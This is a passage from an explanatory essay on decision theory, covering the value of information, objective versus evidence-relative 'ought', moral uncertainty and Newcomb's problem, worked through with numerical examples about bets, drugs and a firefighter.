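| Many soldiers | 90 | 0 | 0.8 | 72 |

Having few soldiers is better by 10 in each column, but having many is better overall because it makes victory more likely. Maximizing expected value violates the sure-thing principle here because the probability of victory differs between the two rows.

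Charlow gives a similar example in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*. A person who loves smoking would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. So "if you get cancer or you don't, it's better to smoke" seems true, at least as a summary of the two cases. She is certain to either get cancer or not, so modus ponens yields the absurd conclusion that it is better to smoke. Charlow argues that the usual ways of rescuing modus ponens don't work here. Dowell would blame a change in what "better" measures. For example, when Henry supposes that his side will win, he sets aside his soldiers' wish to win, which matters most when the result is open.

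An agent who maximises expected value can test such an argument without settling which rule of logic is at fault. She should pick one option and one rival, and make sure that she can choose the option without knowing which case is actual. The option must then be better than the rival in every case, and the choice between them must leave the probabilities of the cases unchanged. (If her choice is a sign of the case but has no effect on it, philosophers disagree about whether the argument is safe, as they do about taking both boxes in the predictor problem.)

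Dowell's garden party example passes the test. If etiquette requires a hat at all daytime parties, a guest who doesn't know whether the party is before or after lunch should wear one, because wearing a hat is better in both cases and doesn't affect the time of the party. An option can fail the test and still be the right choice. Keeping the money is better than betting on A only if A loses, so the agent can't justify it by cases either. She has to weigh the 9 she might win against the 10 she might lose.

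## Taking advice and buying information before choosing

So far the agent has weighed the 9 against the 10 knowing only the odds. She might instead ask someone who knows more. Suppose the race is over, the result is in an envelope, and a clerk who has read it tells her that she ought to bet on A. She will probably admit that she was wrong to conclude that she ought to keep her money, and buy a ticket for A.

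If what she ought to do depends on her evidence, it is hard to say what she was wrong about, since her evidence favoured keeping the money. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson, like Graham, uses advice of this kind to defend objectivism. Alfred is ill and will recover only if he drinks a certain medicine. We know this, but he doesn't believe it. If he asks us whether he ought to drink the medicine, it would be weird to reply that we can't tell until he says what he believes about it. He ought to drink it whatever he believes, and we should tell him so.

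Alfred's advisers know what will cure him, though. If he had to choose among Jill's three drugs and we knew no more than he did, we would tell him to take the safe one. So his case, like the stable hand's remark, also fits the view that "ought" refers to the best evidence anyone in the conversation has.

According to Kiesewetter's *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), Thomson later weakened her view and held, roughly, that "ought" depends only on facts that some human being knows or could know. This doesn't help if the clerk refuses to talk. Someone still knows that A has won, so the agent still ought to bet on A, and she knows that she ought to bet on one horse or the other. Kiesewetter makes the same objection using the example of a doctor who knows that somebody she cannot reach has identified the cure.

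### The evidence at the time of the bet

Kiesewetter thinks that "ought" depends on the agent's evidence, so he has to explain how the clerk can be right. H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross held that an adviser changes the agent's evidence and so makes his own advice true. On this view, "you ought to bet on A" is like telling a driver "you want to go left at the light". Kiesewetter objects that the clerk's remark would still be false when he made it, even though he seems to have answered the agent's question correctly.

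He also doesn't think that the clerk is using "ought" in a sense tied to the clerk's own evidence. If the clerk were, he would not be contradicting her when he said "No, you ought to bet on A", and she would have nothing to take back. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who let the relevant information vary, had already pointed this out.

Kiesewetter's solution is that what an agent ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence she will have then, not on the evidence she has when someone makes the judgment. Suppose betting closes at noon. If the clerk tells her the result at five to twelve, she will have it by noon, so his advice is true when he gives it. Her earlier conclusion was false, however reasonable it was. This also explains why she would say "I don't know yet what I ought to do" rather than "I ought to keep my money" if she knew that the clerk might talk.

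If the clerk is out of earshot, she ought to keep her money, and Kiesewetter thinks the clerk should agree, though he may regret it. If she hears him but doesn't trust him, what she ought to do depends on whether she has good reason not to. If she has none, the result is part of her available evidence, and she ought to bet on A.

The case is more awkward if the clerk decides to keep the result to himself. If he then told her that she ought to keep her money, he would be saying something true, even though he knows that A has won. Kiesewetter accepts this but says that the remark would be misleading, because it implies that the clerk is relying on the best information he could give her. The remark does seem misleading, but it is still odd that the clerk can make either piece of advice true by deciding whether to share what he knows.

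### What a tip is worth

The agent already knows that the clerk will tell her to bet, but she needs to know which horse to bet on. If he charges for the horse's name, decision theory can determine how much she should be willing to pay. Schwarz explains in a post on decision theory that in Newcomb's problem, there is no need to ask an informed friend for advice, because he would give the same advice whatever he had seen.

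A tip that is certain to be right is worth 9, because she would gain 9 with it and can expect no more than 0 without it. If she already thought A had a 70% chance, she could expect to gain 3.3 by betting on A without the tip, so she should pay no more than 5.7 for it.

Now suppose the horses have even chances again, and the tip is right with probability $q$ whichever horse has won. Betting on the horse it names is worth

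$$9q - 10(1-q) = 19q - 10.$$

A tip that is right 70% of the time is worth 3.3, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 7.1. At 10/19, or about 53%, the value falls to zero. It does not become negative, because she can ignore the tip and keep her money. This is an advantage over the broker described earlier, who places the bet himself. If he only guesses, he loses her half a unit on average even if he charges nothing. (A tip that is right less than 9/19 of the time, about 47%, is useful again, because she can bet on the other horse.)

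A single tip that is right 52% of the time is worth nothing to her, because it gives some evidence about the race but not enough to justify a bet. Two such tips are worth about 0.13 together if they are independent. If both name A, the chance that A has won is about 54%, which is just enough to justify a bet. If they disagree, she doesn't bet.

Jill would need a much better source, because she should prescribe one of the risky drugs only if she is more than 93% sure that it is the cure. A test that identifies the cure correctly 90% of the time is therefore worthless to her. A test that is right 95% of the time is worth 2.5, and a perfect one is worth 10, the difference in value between a complete cure and drug A.

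### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The 70% tip shows why. Each entry below is an expected value given the tip the agent receives.

| | Tip names A (0.5) | Tip names B (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A regardless | 3.3 | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| Bet on B regardless | −4.3 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Keep the money regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
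| Hear the tip, then choose | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

An agent who chooses now has to pick one of the first three rows. If she waits, she can take the highest figure in each column. Write $e_k$ for the things she might learn. The value of choosing now is on the left, and the value of learning first is on the right:

$$\max_a \sum_k p(e_k)\, EV(a \mid e_k) \;\le\; \sum_k p(e_k)\, \max_a EV(a \mid e_k)$$

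The right side can't be smaller, because after learning any $e_k$ she can still choose whatever she would choose now. It is larger unless one option is best whatever she learns. With the 52% tip, that option is keeping the money.

Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The proof above treats learning as becoming certain of something, but Graves (1989) extends it to uncertain evidence. For example, the agent might glimpse the winning jockey's colours through mist and become more confident in A without being sure.

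Skyrms goes further and lets any kind of experience change her mind, as long as she now trusts the change. If she supposes that she will later give A a 70% chance, she must give A a 70% chance now on that supposition. Ulysses doesn't trust the sirens in this way. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he thinks the rocks will still be dangerous, so he arranges not to hear the song. The agent should likewise avoid a tout who could talk her into backing any horse but whose picks win only half the time.

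The proof also assumes that learning costs nothing and doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. At the races, the agent would gain nothing by opening the envelope if the clerk saw her do it and stopped selling tickets.

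Finally, she has to be certain that she will draw the right conclusion from what she learns and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly but always picks the worst option, so better information only helps him lose.

### When it is better not to know

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes cases where an agent should refuse free information even though she will reason and choose well. In the simplest, adapted from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you like suspense. If you read a plot summary first, you will know who the villain is and will then prefer the biography, so you should choose a book without reading the summary.

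Schwarz concludes that the proof describes learning incorrectly. When you read a book's summary, you learn who the villain is, but you also learn that you now know it. The second fact ruins the book, because your enjoyment depends on whether you know the villain, not on which character it is. Similarly, if the agent were about to watch the race live and the suspense were worth more than 9 to her, she should turn down even a free and perfect tip.

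Two of his other cases involve predictions and assume causal decision theory, the version that judges an option by what it would cause. In one, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read the note, you will take the box the psychologist expected and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents.

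In the other case, before you choose a box, you may look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box. But looking cannot change what she put there, so from where you stand now, the black box is worth only 50 cents on average, and looking harms you because it is misleading evidence about the boxes.

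Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory if the information is really free and affects the agent's beliefs only about the state of the world. Schwarz thinks some cases suggest that this argument is mistaken. They agree that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it is a sign of. In a version of Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends refusing a free look inside a closed box.

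None of this gives the agent a reason to refuse the clerk's envelope, because the race is over, nobody has placed money based on a prediction of whether she will look, and she wants the result only to help her bet.

But even when each piece of free information is worth having, always waiting for more may be a bad policy. Skyrms imagines an agent who always has more to learn and can always put off the decision a little longer. If she took every opportunity to learn, she would never act.

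### Research is never the best option either

Suppose the clerk charges 2 for a perfect tip. If the agent pays, she ends up with 7, as with the perfect broker. Decision theory recommends paying, although she knows that one of the tickets would bring her 9 if she bought it straight away.

The same is true of any inquiry whose only purpose is to find out which available option is best. If a perfect test causes a delay that lowers the value of John's outcome by 3, testing yields 47 whichever drug is the cure. Jill should order the test, since drug A would yield only 40, even though she knows that immediate treatment with one of the other two drugs would yield 50. A theory that ranked these options only by actual value would always rank immediate treatment with the cure first and the test second. Even a free, instant test could only tie for first.

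An objectivist can reply that agents have derivative reasons to investigate. On this view, the agent ought to bet on the winner, and learning the result would help her do it. Kiesewetter rejects objectivism, but he grants that it straightforwardly explains why people seek evidence, since evidence normally brings them closer to doing what they objectively ought to do.

The strength of these reasons must depend on more than the chance of backing the winner. A tip that is right 60% of the time raises that chance from 50% to 60%, but it is worth only 1.4, so the agent should not pay 2 for it. An objectivist who also considers how much the agent stands to gain or lose will end up calculating the expected value of information like everyone else. If Graham's conscientious person measures wrongness by lost value, she would buy the perfect tip for 2, because she would then be certain to fall only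 2 short of the best result. But she would also have to believe that buying it was slightly wrong.

Kiesewetter finds this kind of combination irrational. He thinks a rational agent intends to do what she believes she ought to do, so an objectivist who believes she ought not to buy the tip can't rationally buy it. Graham would presumably deny that rational people always avoid what they believe to be wrong.

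Another objectivist might say that when the clerk makes his offer, the agent is choosing only between buying the tip and declining it. If she declined, she would keep her money and get 0, so buying is the better option given all the facts. This reply works only if she would not bet without the tip. If she would happen to back the winner after declining, declining would bring her 9 and she ought to decline. If she can also buy a ticket at the same counter, betting on the winner is already one of her present options.

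Inquiry is also a problem for Kiesewetter. Suppose Jill has to prescribe a drug tomorrow, and she would learn that C is the cure if she spent tonight reading in the library. If what she ought to prescribe depends on the evidence she has tomorrow, she ought to prescribe C if she reads and A if she goes to bed. Either way, she can know what she ought to do, so it is unclear how reading helps her find out.

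He therefore revises his view. What Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have then if, from now on, she looked for evidence as she ought to. If her evidence tonight supports going to the library, it is already true that she ought to prescribe C tomorrow, and she can discover this by reading. If she instead goes to bed and wakes up too late to read, she then ought to prescribe A. Evidence she has no reason to look for doesn't count, so if only a former colleague knew the answer and she had no reason to call him, she ought to prescribe A.

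On the revised view, if A has won and the agent can buy the perfect tip for 2, she ought to buy it and then bet on A. She doesn't yet know that she ought to bet on A, but she can already buy the tip.

This still doesn't explain how a clerk helps her by volunteering the result when she had no reason to ask for it. Kiesewetter concedes that the clerk doesn't, strictly, help her work out what she ought to do, because she could have done that correctly without him. The clerk helps her because she also cares about how much she gets. Kiesewetter compares this with caring about the truth. Someone who wants to believe only what is true shouldn't believe that a coin has landed heads before she has looked, even if it has. Similarly, the agent can want the 9 and still be right to keep her money until the clerk speaks.

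## Choosing when you cannot work out the expected values

In the race, the agent has three options, there are two states, and she knows every value and probability, so she can work out the expected values in a few seconds. Real choices are rarely so simple. An agent who cannot tell which option has the highest expected value is in much the same position as one who cannot tell which will turn out best. Telling her to maximise expected value may help her no more than telling her, as Moore would, to do whatever will in fact have the best result.

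### Feldman's objection

Many utilitarians moved from actual to expected value because they wanted a theory that people could use. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) argues that the move makes the theory even harder to use. He uses Jackson's drug case with new numbers. The safe drug is worth 75, each risky drug is worth either 100 or −100, and giving nothing is worth −50. With these numbers, the safe drug has by far the highest expected value, since each risky drug has an expected value of 0. But to reach that result in a real surgery, Jill would have to list all her options and every possible outcome of each, give every outcome a value and a probability, then multiply, add and compare.

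Feldman found that at least 24,000 drugs were available on prescription in the United States. Jill could also vary the dose and combine the drugs, so she has millions of options. He takes an outcome to be a complete history of how the world might go. In one of his examples, the patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill would need a value and a probability for each of thousands of histories. She can't get them from her own opinions, because she has no opinion about histories she has never thought of. Feldman calls the search for expected value "double-daunting" because finding an option's actual value would require only one history, the one that would actually follow.

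This comparison is a little unfair. Jill needs only one history to find the actual value, but she cannot work out which one it is by thinking. She can also take shortcuts with expected values. If a risky drug has a probability $p$ of being the cure, its expected value on Feldman's figures is $200p - 100$, which is more than 75 only when $p$ is above 87.5%. So she doesn't need an exact probability, only confidence that $p$ is no higher than that for either risky drug. She can also leave out the future dictators if she has no reason to think that one drug makes them more likely than another.

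J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian whom Feldman quotes, was content with imprecise methods of this kind and thought we might sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman answers that if guesswork is good enough for expected value, it is good enough for actual value too. But someone who guesses which drug will turn out best picks one of the risky ones, which is worth 0 on average, while someone who makes a rough guess at the expected values picks the safe drug, which is worth 75.

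Feldman is more persuasive when he attacks the idea that maximising expected value at least keeps an agent free of blame. He imagines a doctor who has been drinking, keeps getting his sums wrong, and finally hands over the first free sample in his drawer. The doctor is to blame even though the sample happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value on his evidence. Another doctor checks his calculations twice but prescribes the wrong treatment because a burst of solar radiation has made his calculator malfunction, and he is not to blame. Luck can therefore determine whether an agent maximises expected value, just as it can with actual value.

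Feldman suggests that people who don't know what they ought to do could, for example, ask an expert, follow their conscience or toss a coin. He allows that calculating expected values makes sense when there are few options and the figures are easy to find, as in the bet on the horses, but he thinks such cases are rare.

### Does prospectivism escape the problem?

Feldman's difficulty applies to prospectivism too, as Mason accepts, because an agent may be unable to work out which option has the best prospect. Almost anyone can follow an instruction to put one foot in front of the other until they reach the door, but only a very wise person can follow an instruction to balance magnanimity and justice correctly. Prospectivism guides action in the sense that a reasonably capable person could follow it, but it often fails to guide the particular person who is choosing, who may be less capable.

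Holly Smith showed this with a medical case, which Mason simplifies. Jill now has three treatments. If she gives the first, her patient will most likely lose a foot. One of the other two will cure him and the other will kill him. Her evidence shows which is which, and she knows that a more reasonable doctor could work it out, but she can't. She therefore knows that the first treatment doesn't have the best prospect on her evidence, because one of the other two does. Yet in a clear sense she shouldn't risk either of them.

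A prospectivist could avoid the example by using Jill's actual beliefs, however crazy, which give the first treatment the best prospect. Ross went further, holding that a person should do what he thinks most suitable. As Mason points out, this is useless to someone who asks for advice because she doesn't know whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good results. She would learn only that she should do what she thinks right. Basing the standard more on the agent's own beliefs makes it easier for her to meet but gives her less guidance.

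Mason concludes that examples of this kind count equally against objectivism and prospectivism. Both theories set a goal without guaranteeing that every agent can work out how to reach it. An agent who can't work this out will need a further "ought" that takes account of her limits.

### The firefighter's lost card

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give a numerical example of the problem, which they develop from one by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A firefighter can enter a burning building by the left, middle or right door. She doesn't know exactly where the residents are, but on the way she uses her beliefs about where they might be to calculate the expected value of each door, and she writes the results on a card. When she runs towards the building, the card is gone. If she stopped to repeat the calculation, everyone inside would die.

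She remembers that the middle door has an expected value of 9. Of the other two, one has an expected value of 10 and the other 0, but she can't remember which is which. In fact, the right-hand door has 10. Her beliefs about the residents haven't changed, so the expected values are still what they were when she wrote them down.

| | The right door has 10 (0.5) | The left door has 10 (0.5) | Average |
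|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle door | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right door | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the middle door, and it is hard to disagree. But she knows that the middle door doesn't maximise expected value. The table matches Spencer's three boxes, except that its cells contain expected values instead of dollars.

The last column shows what Spencer and Wells think she should maximise, the expectation of the expected value. With $C$ for the agent's degree of belief, they define it as

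$$EV_2(a) = \sum_v v \; C\bigl(EV(a) = v\bigr)$$

For the right door, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If an agent is certain of her expected values, as the bettor is, each option's $EV_2$ equals its expected value.

Oddie and Menzies had proposed something similar for objective chances. As Feldman explains in an appendix, they hold that an agent should aim at the option with the highest expected value according to the true chances. Since she seldom knows those chances, in practice she should average over her hypotheses about them. Suppose the bettor learns that one horse has an 80% chance of winning, but not which horse. By the true chances, a bet on that horse is worth 5.2 and a bet on the other is worth −6.2. Each bet averages −0.5 for her, so she should keep her money, even though she knows that one of the bets has a higher expected value by the true chances than keeping it.

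One response to the firefighter case is that decision theory is only for ideal agents, who never lose track of what follows from their own beliefs. Spencer and Wells think it should cover ordinary agents too. If it doesn't, it offers no advice to people who are short of time, who are among those who most need it.

Another response, equivalent to the second-level calculation, is to treat her memory of the card as her evidence and start again with the table above. The middle door then has the best prospect, so the puzzle seems to disappear. But she still has her detailed beliefs about where the residents are, and this response sets them aside because she can't use them in time.

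Kagan (2018), in *The paradox of methods*, describes a more general problem. Moral theorists often state a principle, admit that people can't always tell what it requires, and then offer a method for such cases. When the method selects a different act from the one the principle requires, the theorist seems to have given contradictory advice. An expected value theorist who sends the firefighter through the middle door faces this problem too. She must either say that maximising expected value is not always rational or, as Graham does for the drug case, explain why a sensible person would knowingly fail to do what she ought to do.

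### How many levels?

The same thing can happen again. Suppose the firefighter had written second-level values on her card and now remembered only that the middle door had 9 and that the other two had 10 and 0 in some order. She would know that the middle door didn't maximise $EV_2$, and she should still take it. Spencer and Wells therefore define a whole series of quantities, each of which is the expectation of the one before:

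$$EV_n(a) = \sum_v v \; C\bigl(EV_{n-1}(a) = v\bigr)$$

Spencer thinks that we can construct a case like this for virtually any quantity. If so, there is no single quantity that a rational agent always maximises. He proposes that she should go by whichever quantity best promotes actual value among those she can use on the occasion. Roughly, to use a quantity, she must be able to know that a particular option has the most of it. The bettor can use expected value, so she should. The firefighter can't, but she can use $EV_2$.

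This stops the series at the first level the agent can use, but there may be no such level. She might be unsure of her figures at every level, or have no figures at all. It may also ask too much of her again, if she first has to compare all the quantities to find the best one she can use. Perhaps she doesn't have to, since the firefighter can see at a glance that a sure 9 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0, without having heard of iterated expectations.

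### Not knowing what is valuable

So far the agent has known how good each outcome would be. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) considers people who know the relevant facts but are unsure which moral theory is true. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability, at a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely, at 100. If Susan splits it, each will survive at 49. A patient who gets none will die, which counts as 0.

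Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts. She thinks it equally likely that it has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's. From the welfare figures, we can work out the value of each option on each view:

| | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (0.5) | It has the same value as human welfare (0.5) | Expected value |
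|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug achieves 1 less than giving it all to Anne on the first view, and 2 less than giving it all to Charlotte on the second, so Susan knows that splitting is wrong whichever view is true. Yet MacAskill and colleagues think she would be morally reckless to do anything else, because each other option might be extremely wrong. Splitting has the highest expected value as long as she puts the chance that chimpanzees count fully between about 2% and 96%.

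These sums make sense because both views measure Anne's welfare on the same scale. Other moral theories may share no scale, and some only rank options, with no measure of how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising this kind of expected value only where the theories are comparable, and develop other methods for the rest. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that this expected value is undefined even on very undemanding definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of choice under moral uncertainty has pathological results. This is a serious problem for a general rule, but less of a problem for the judgment about Susan, since one can see without calculating that two of her options risk a grave wrong and the third doesn't.

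### Does moral ignorance count?

Some critics, among them Brian Weatherson, think the correct moral theory settles what Susan ought to do, whatever she believes about it. If chimpanzees count as much as humans, she ought to give the drug to Charlotte. These critics can still hold that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug, because she is ignorant about medicine rather than morality, and on this view only ignorance of ordinary facts changes what a person ought to do.

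One argument for treating the two kinds of ignorance differently is that a good doctor cares about her patients, not about avoiding wrongdoing as such. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both, and that if she comes to believe an act is wrong, this should change what else she cares about. They also describe an agent who must press one of two buttons and knows only that one moral theory permits both, while another permits only the first. She should clearly press the first. But this example doesn't settle the dispute, because she also doesn't know what the buttons do, and a critic can say that this ignorance is what matters.

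Another of their cases is harder for the critic to explain. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about animals and explains her reasons. It seems that she should buy it. Yet on either moral view, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than doing the right thing at once. If the letter were certain to identify the true view, she could expect to achieve 75 units of welfare instead of 73.5, so it would be worth up to 1.5 units to her. As with the clerk's tip, a theory based only on what is in fact right can't explain why she should pay.

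The firefighter case is also a problem for the critic. She knows what she believes about the residents, and those beliefs determine by arithmetic which door has the highest expected value. A critic may say that she has forgotten an ordinary fact, what she wrote on the card. But the card would help her only by giving her the result of a calculation. If not knowing that result can change what she ought to do, the critic can't dismiss Susan's doubts merely because they aren't about ordinary facts. He has to explain why moral ignorance is different. He might say that a decent person would know that chimpanzees matter, but that is hard to believe when thoughtful people disagree about it.

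When Susan decides that she ought to split the drug, she doesn't give up either moral view, although both forbid splitting it. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "ought" works at different levels. The first level concerns what is right according to a moral theory, and the second concerns what to do when we are unsure about the first. She could then be unsure about the second level too, and so on. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap?* describes this regress and the worry that it makes every action a leap of faith, but finds the worry at odds with everyday experience, in which people only occasionally consult a rule before acting.

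Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that under certain conditions the scores converge as the levels go up. For example, suppose two theories give an act scores of 0 and 10, and the agent is unsure how to combine them. One rule weights the scores equally, and a more cautious rule gives 70% of the weight to the lower score. The rules produce 5 and 3. If she applies both rules to these new scores, she gets 4 and 3.6, then 3.8 and 3.72, and the scores converge on 3.75. But if one rule counts only the lower score and the other only the higher, she gets 0 and 10 at every level. Even when the scores converge, this helps only someone who can work out the limit, which the firefighter has no time to do.

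### The argument from guidance

Jackson rejected actual value because an agent can't act on what she doesn't know. If that is a good enough reason, it also counts against expected value whenever she can't work it out. Decision theorists therefore can't claim that the rule to maximize expected value always guides action. They can still claim that expected value is often usable when actual value isn't, as it is for the bettor, and for Jill if she has a rough idea of the probabilities.

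Expected value also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on guidance. Mason imagines a company that wants as much profit as possible and uses a computer program to choose its investments. The directors would want the program to pick the investments with the best prospects. They wouldn't want it to act only when it was certain of the largest possible gain, or always to choose whatever gave the best chance of that gain, because a smaller profit is still worth having.

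The firefighter wants to save lives and, like the company, has no separate wish to choose the option with the highest expected value. If all that mattered were choosing that option, she would have to guess between the left and right doors, giving up saving 9 people for certain for an even chance of saving 10 or none.

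## When a predictor is involved: choosing against a known better option

The firefighter passes over a better door and the bettor keeps her money because neither can identify the better option. One established version of decision theory recommends passing over a better option even when the agent can identify it, which is harder to defend. It does so in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960.

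An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is almost always right about such choices, put a million dollars in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this and cares only about the money.

| | The opaque box holds a million | The opaque box is empty |
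|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

What she should do depends on which probabilities go into the table. Evidential decision theory weights each cell by the probability of its column given that she chooses its row. This method gave "bet on the winner" a value of 9.

Schwarz's course notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, suppose she is 95% confident that the million is there if she takes one box, and 5% confident that it is there if she takes both. Then:

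- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. It would do so even if the predictor were much less reliable. If he is equally reliable about both choices, he only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory gives a column the same probability in every row if the agent's choice has no effect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the theory as letting probabilities depend on the option causally rather than merely evidentially. Nothing she does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. If $c$ is the probability that it holds the million, then

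$$EV_c(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,c \qquad\qquad EV_c(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,c + 1{,}000$$

and taking both is better by 1,000 whatever $c$ is. At the races the two theories agree, because the agent's bet neither affects the result nor is a sign of it.

Evidential decision theory is attractive because people can use it without settling what causation is, and because it recommends the option the agent would be most glad to learn she will choose. Critics answer that the point of choosing is to bring about good outcomes rather than to receive good news.

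Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking doesn't cause cancer but that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Schwarz gives a smoker's outcomes the values 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. If she thinks cancer is 80% likely given that she smokes and 20% likely given that she doesn't, smoking has an evidential expected value of −7 and abstaining −2. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining, although smoking would make her outcome better by 1 whether or not she is going to get cancer. Evidential theorists reply that a real smoker already feels the desire, which is her evidence about the gene, and that acting on it gives her no further evidence. Most people on both sides think that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though Spencer and Wells note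 that Ellery Eells argued otherwise.

### A better option she can name

Unlike the bettor, the agent who takes one box knows which option is better. She knows that taking both boxes would bring her 1,000 more, but not whether she would get 1,001,000 instead of a million or 1,000 instead of nothing.

Gallow's retelling of the story in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* makes this plain. An evil genius gives you an envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep. You then decide whether to hand her £1,000. The only reason to pay is that she scanned your brain years ago and wrote the cheque for a million if she predicted that you would.

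To know which option is better, the agent needs more than a comparison within each column, since stealing the coat also looked better in every column. Spencer and Wells explain that the actual value of an option she doesn't take depends on what would happen if she took it, and that outcome may be in another column. A thief who is in jail would probably be free if he had left the coat alone. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome is in the same column, because the opaque box would hold the same amount whatever she did.

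*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, one of Schwarz's blog posts on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, discusses the principle that you should not choose an act if you can identify another that you know would leave you better off. The principle forbids taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it allows the bettor to keep her money, since she can identify no such act. Schwarz thinks the principle is appealing because an agent should make the most of her present situation, and someone who passes up 1,000 dollars hasn't done so.

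### The friend who can see into the box

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, gives another argument for taking both boxes. A friend who had looked into the opaque box and wanted you to do well would advise you to take both, because you get 1,000 more that way whether the box is empty or holds the million. You should follow the advice of a friend who knows more than you do, and since you already know what she would say, you can follow it even if she doesn't exist.

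The bettor can't do without her clerk in this way, because she has to hear which horse he names. Schwarz's general principle is that if you prefer one option to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer. This is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, and neither gives the bettor a reason to bet.

People who violate the principle can also be unable to carry out their own plans. Suppose you choose one box, and someone then tells you what it contains and lets you add the other box for a small fee. You wanted to stick with one box, but once you know the contents, you will pay the fee. An agent who follows evidential decision theory therefore refuses even a free look, because if she expects to see the contents, she also expects to take both boxes, which is a sign that the opaque one is empty. In an exercise in Schwarz's notes, she pays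 the predictor 500 to keep the contents secret.

Under a special case of the principle, you should prefer one option to another if you know it is better in light of all the relevant facts. Jill and the rescuers have to rely on probabilities because they don't know which option is best in this sense. The agent in Newcomb's problem does know, so the usual reason for using expected value doesn't apply.

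### Ahmed's replies

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory and taking one box, thinks the friend principle has counterexamples. In one, a soldier can buy a suit of armour before tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. Armour would greatly improve her chances of surviving, and she values her life much more than drink, so she should buy it. But if a time traveller told her that she was going to die, Ahmed says, armour would be a waste of money, and if she learned that she was going to live, she wouldn't need it. She would therefore prefer the drink whichever she was told, even though she should buy the armour if she hasn't been told.

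Schwarz doesn't find this persuasive. If the soldier hears that she will die and decides against the armour, she should think it quite likely that she will die from a blow that armour would have stopped, and she can hardly be content with her decision. If she hears that she will live and decides to buy the armour, she should think it may well be what saves her. Schwarz suspects that people's judgments about the soldier will divide in the same way as their judgments about Newcomb's boxes. If so, the example won't persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to take one box.

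Ahmed has a different reply to the identifiable-alternative principle. He thinks that whatever supports it for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, and that causal decision theory violates it for sequences. In his example, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds 100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, but before opening anything, she has to bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins 25 or loses 75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins 75 or loses 25.

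| | He expected one box | He expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | 175 | −25 |

When she bets, she is almost sure that he was right, so she bets that he was, as causal decision theory recommends. She therefore ends up in the first row or the third. But in both columns, the fourth row is better than the first by 50, and the second is better than the third by 50. She can therefore identify a sequence of choices that would have left her better off.

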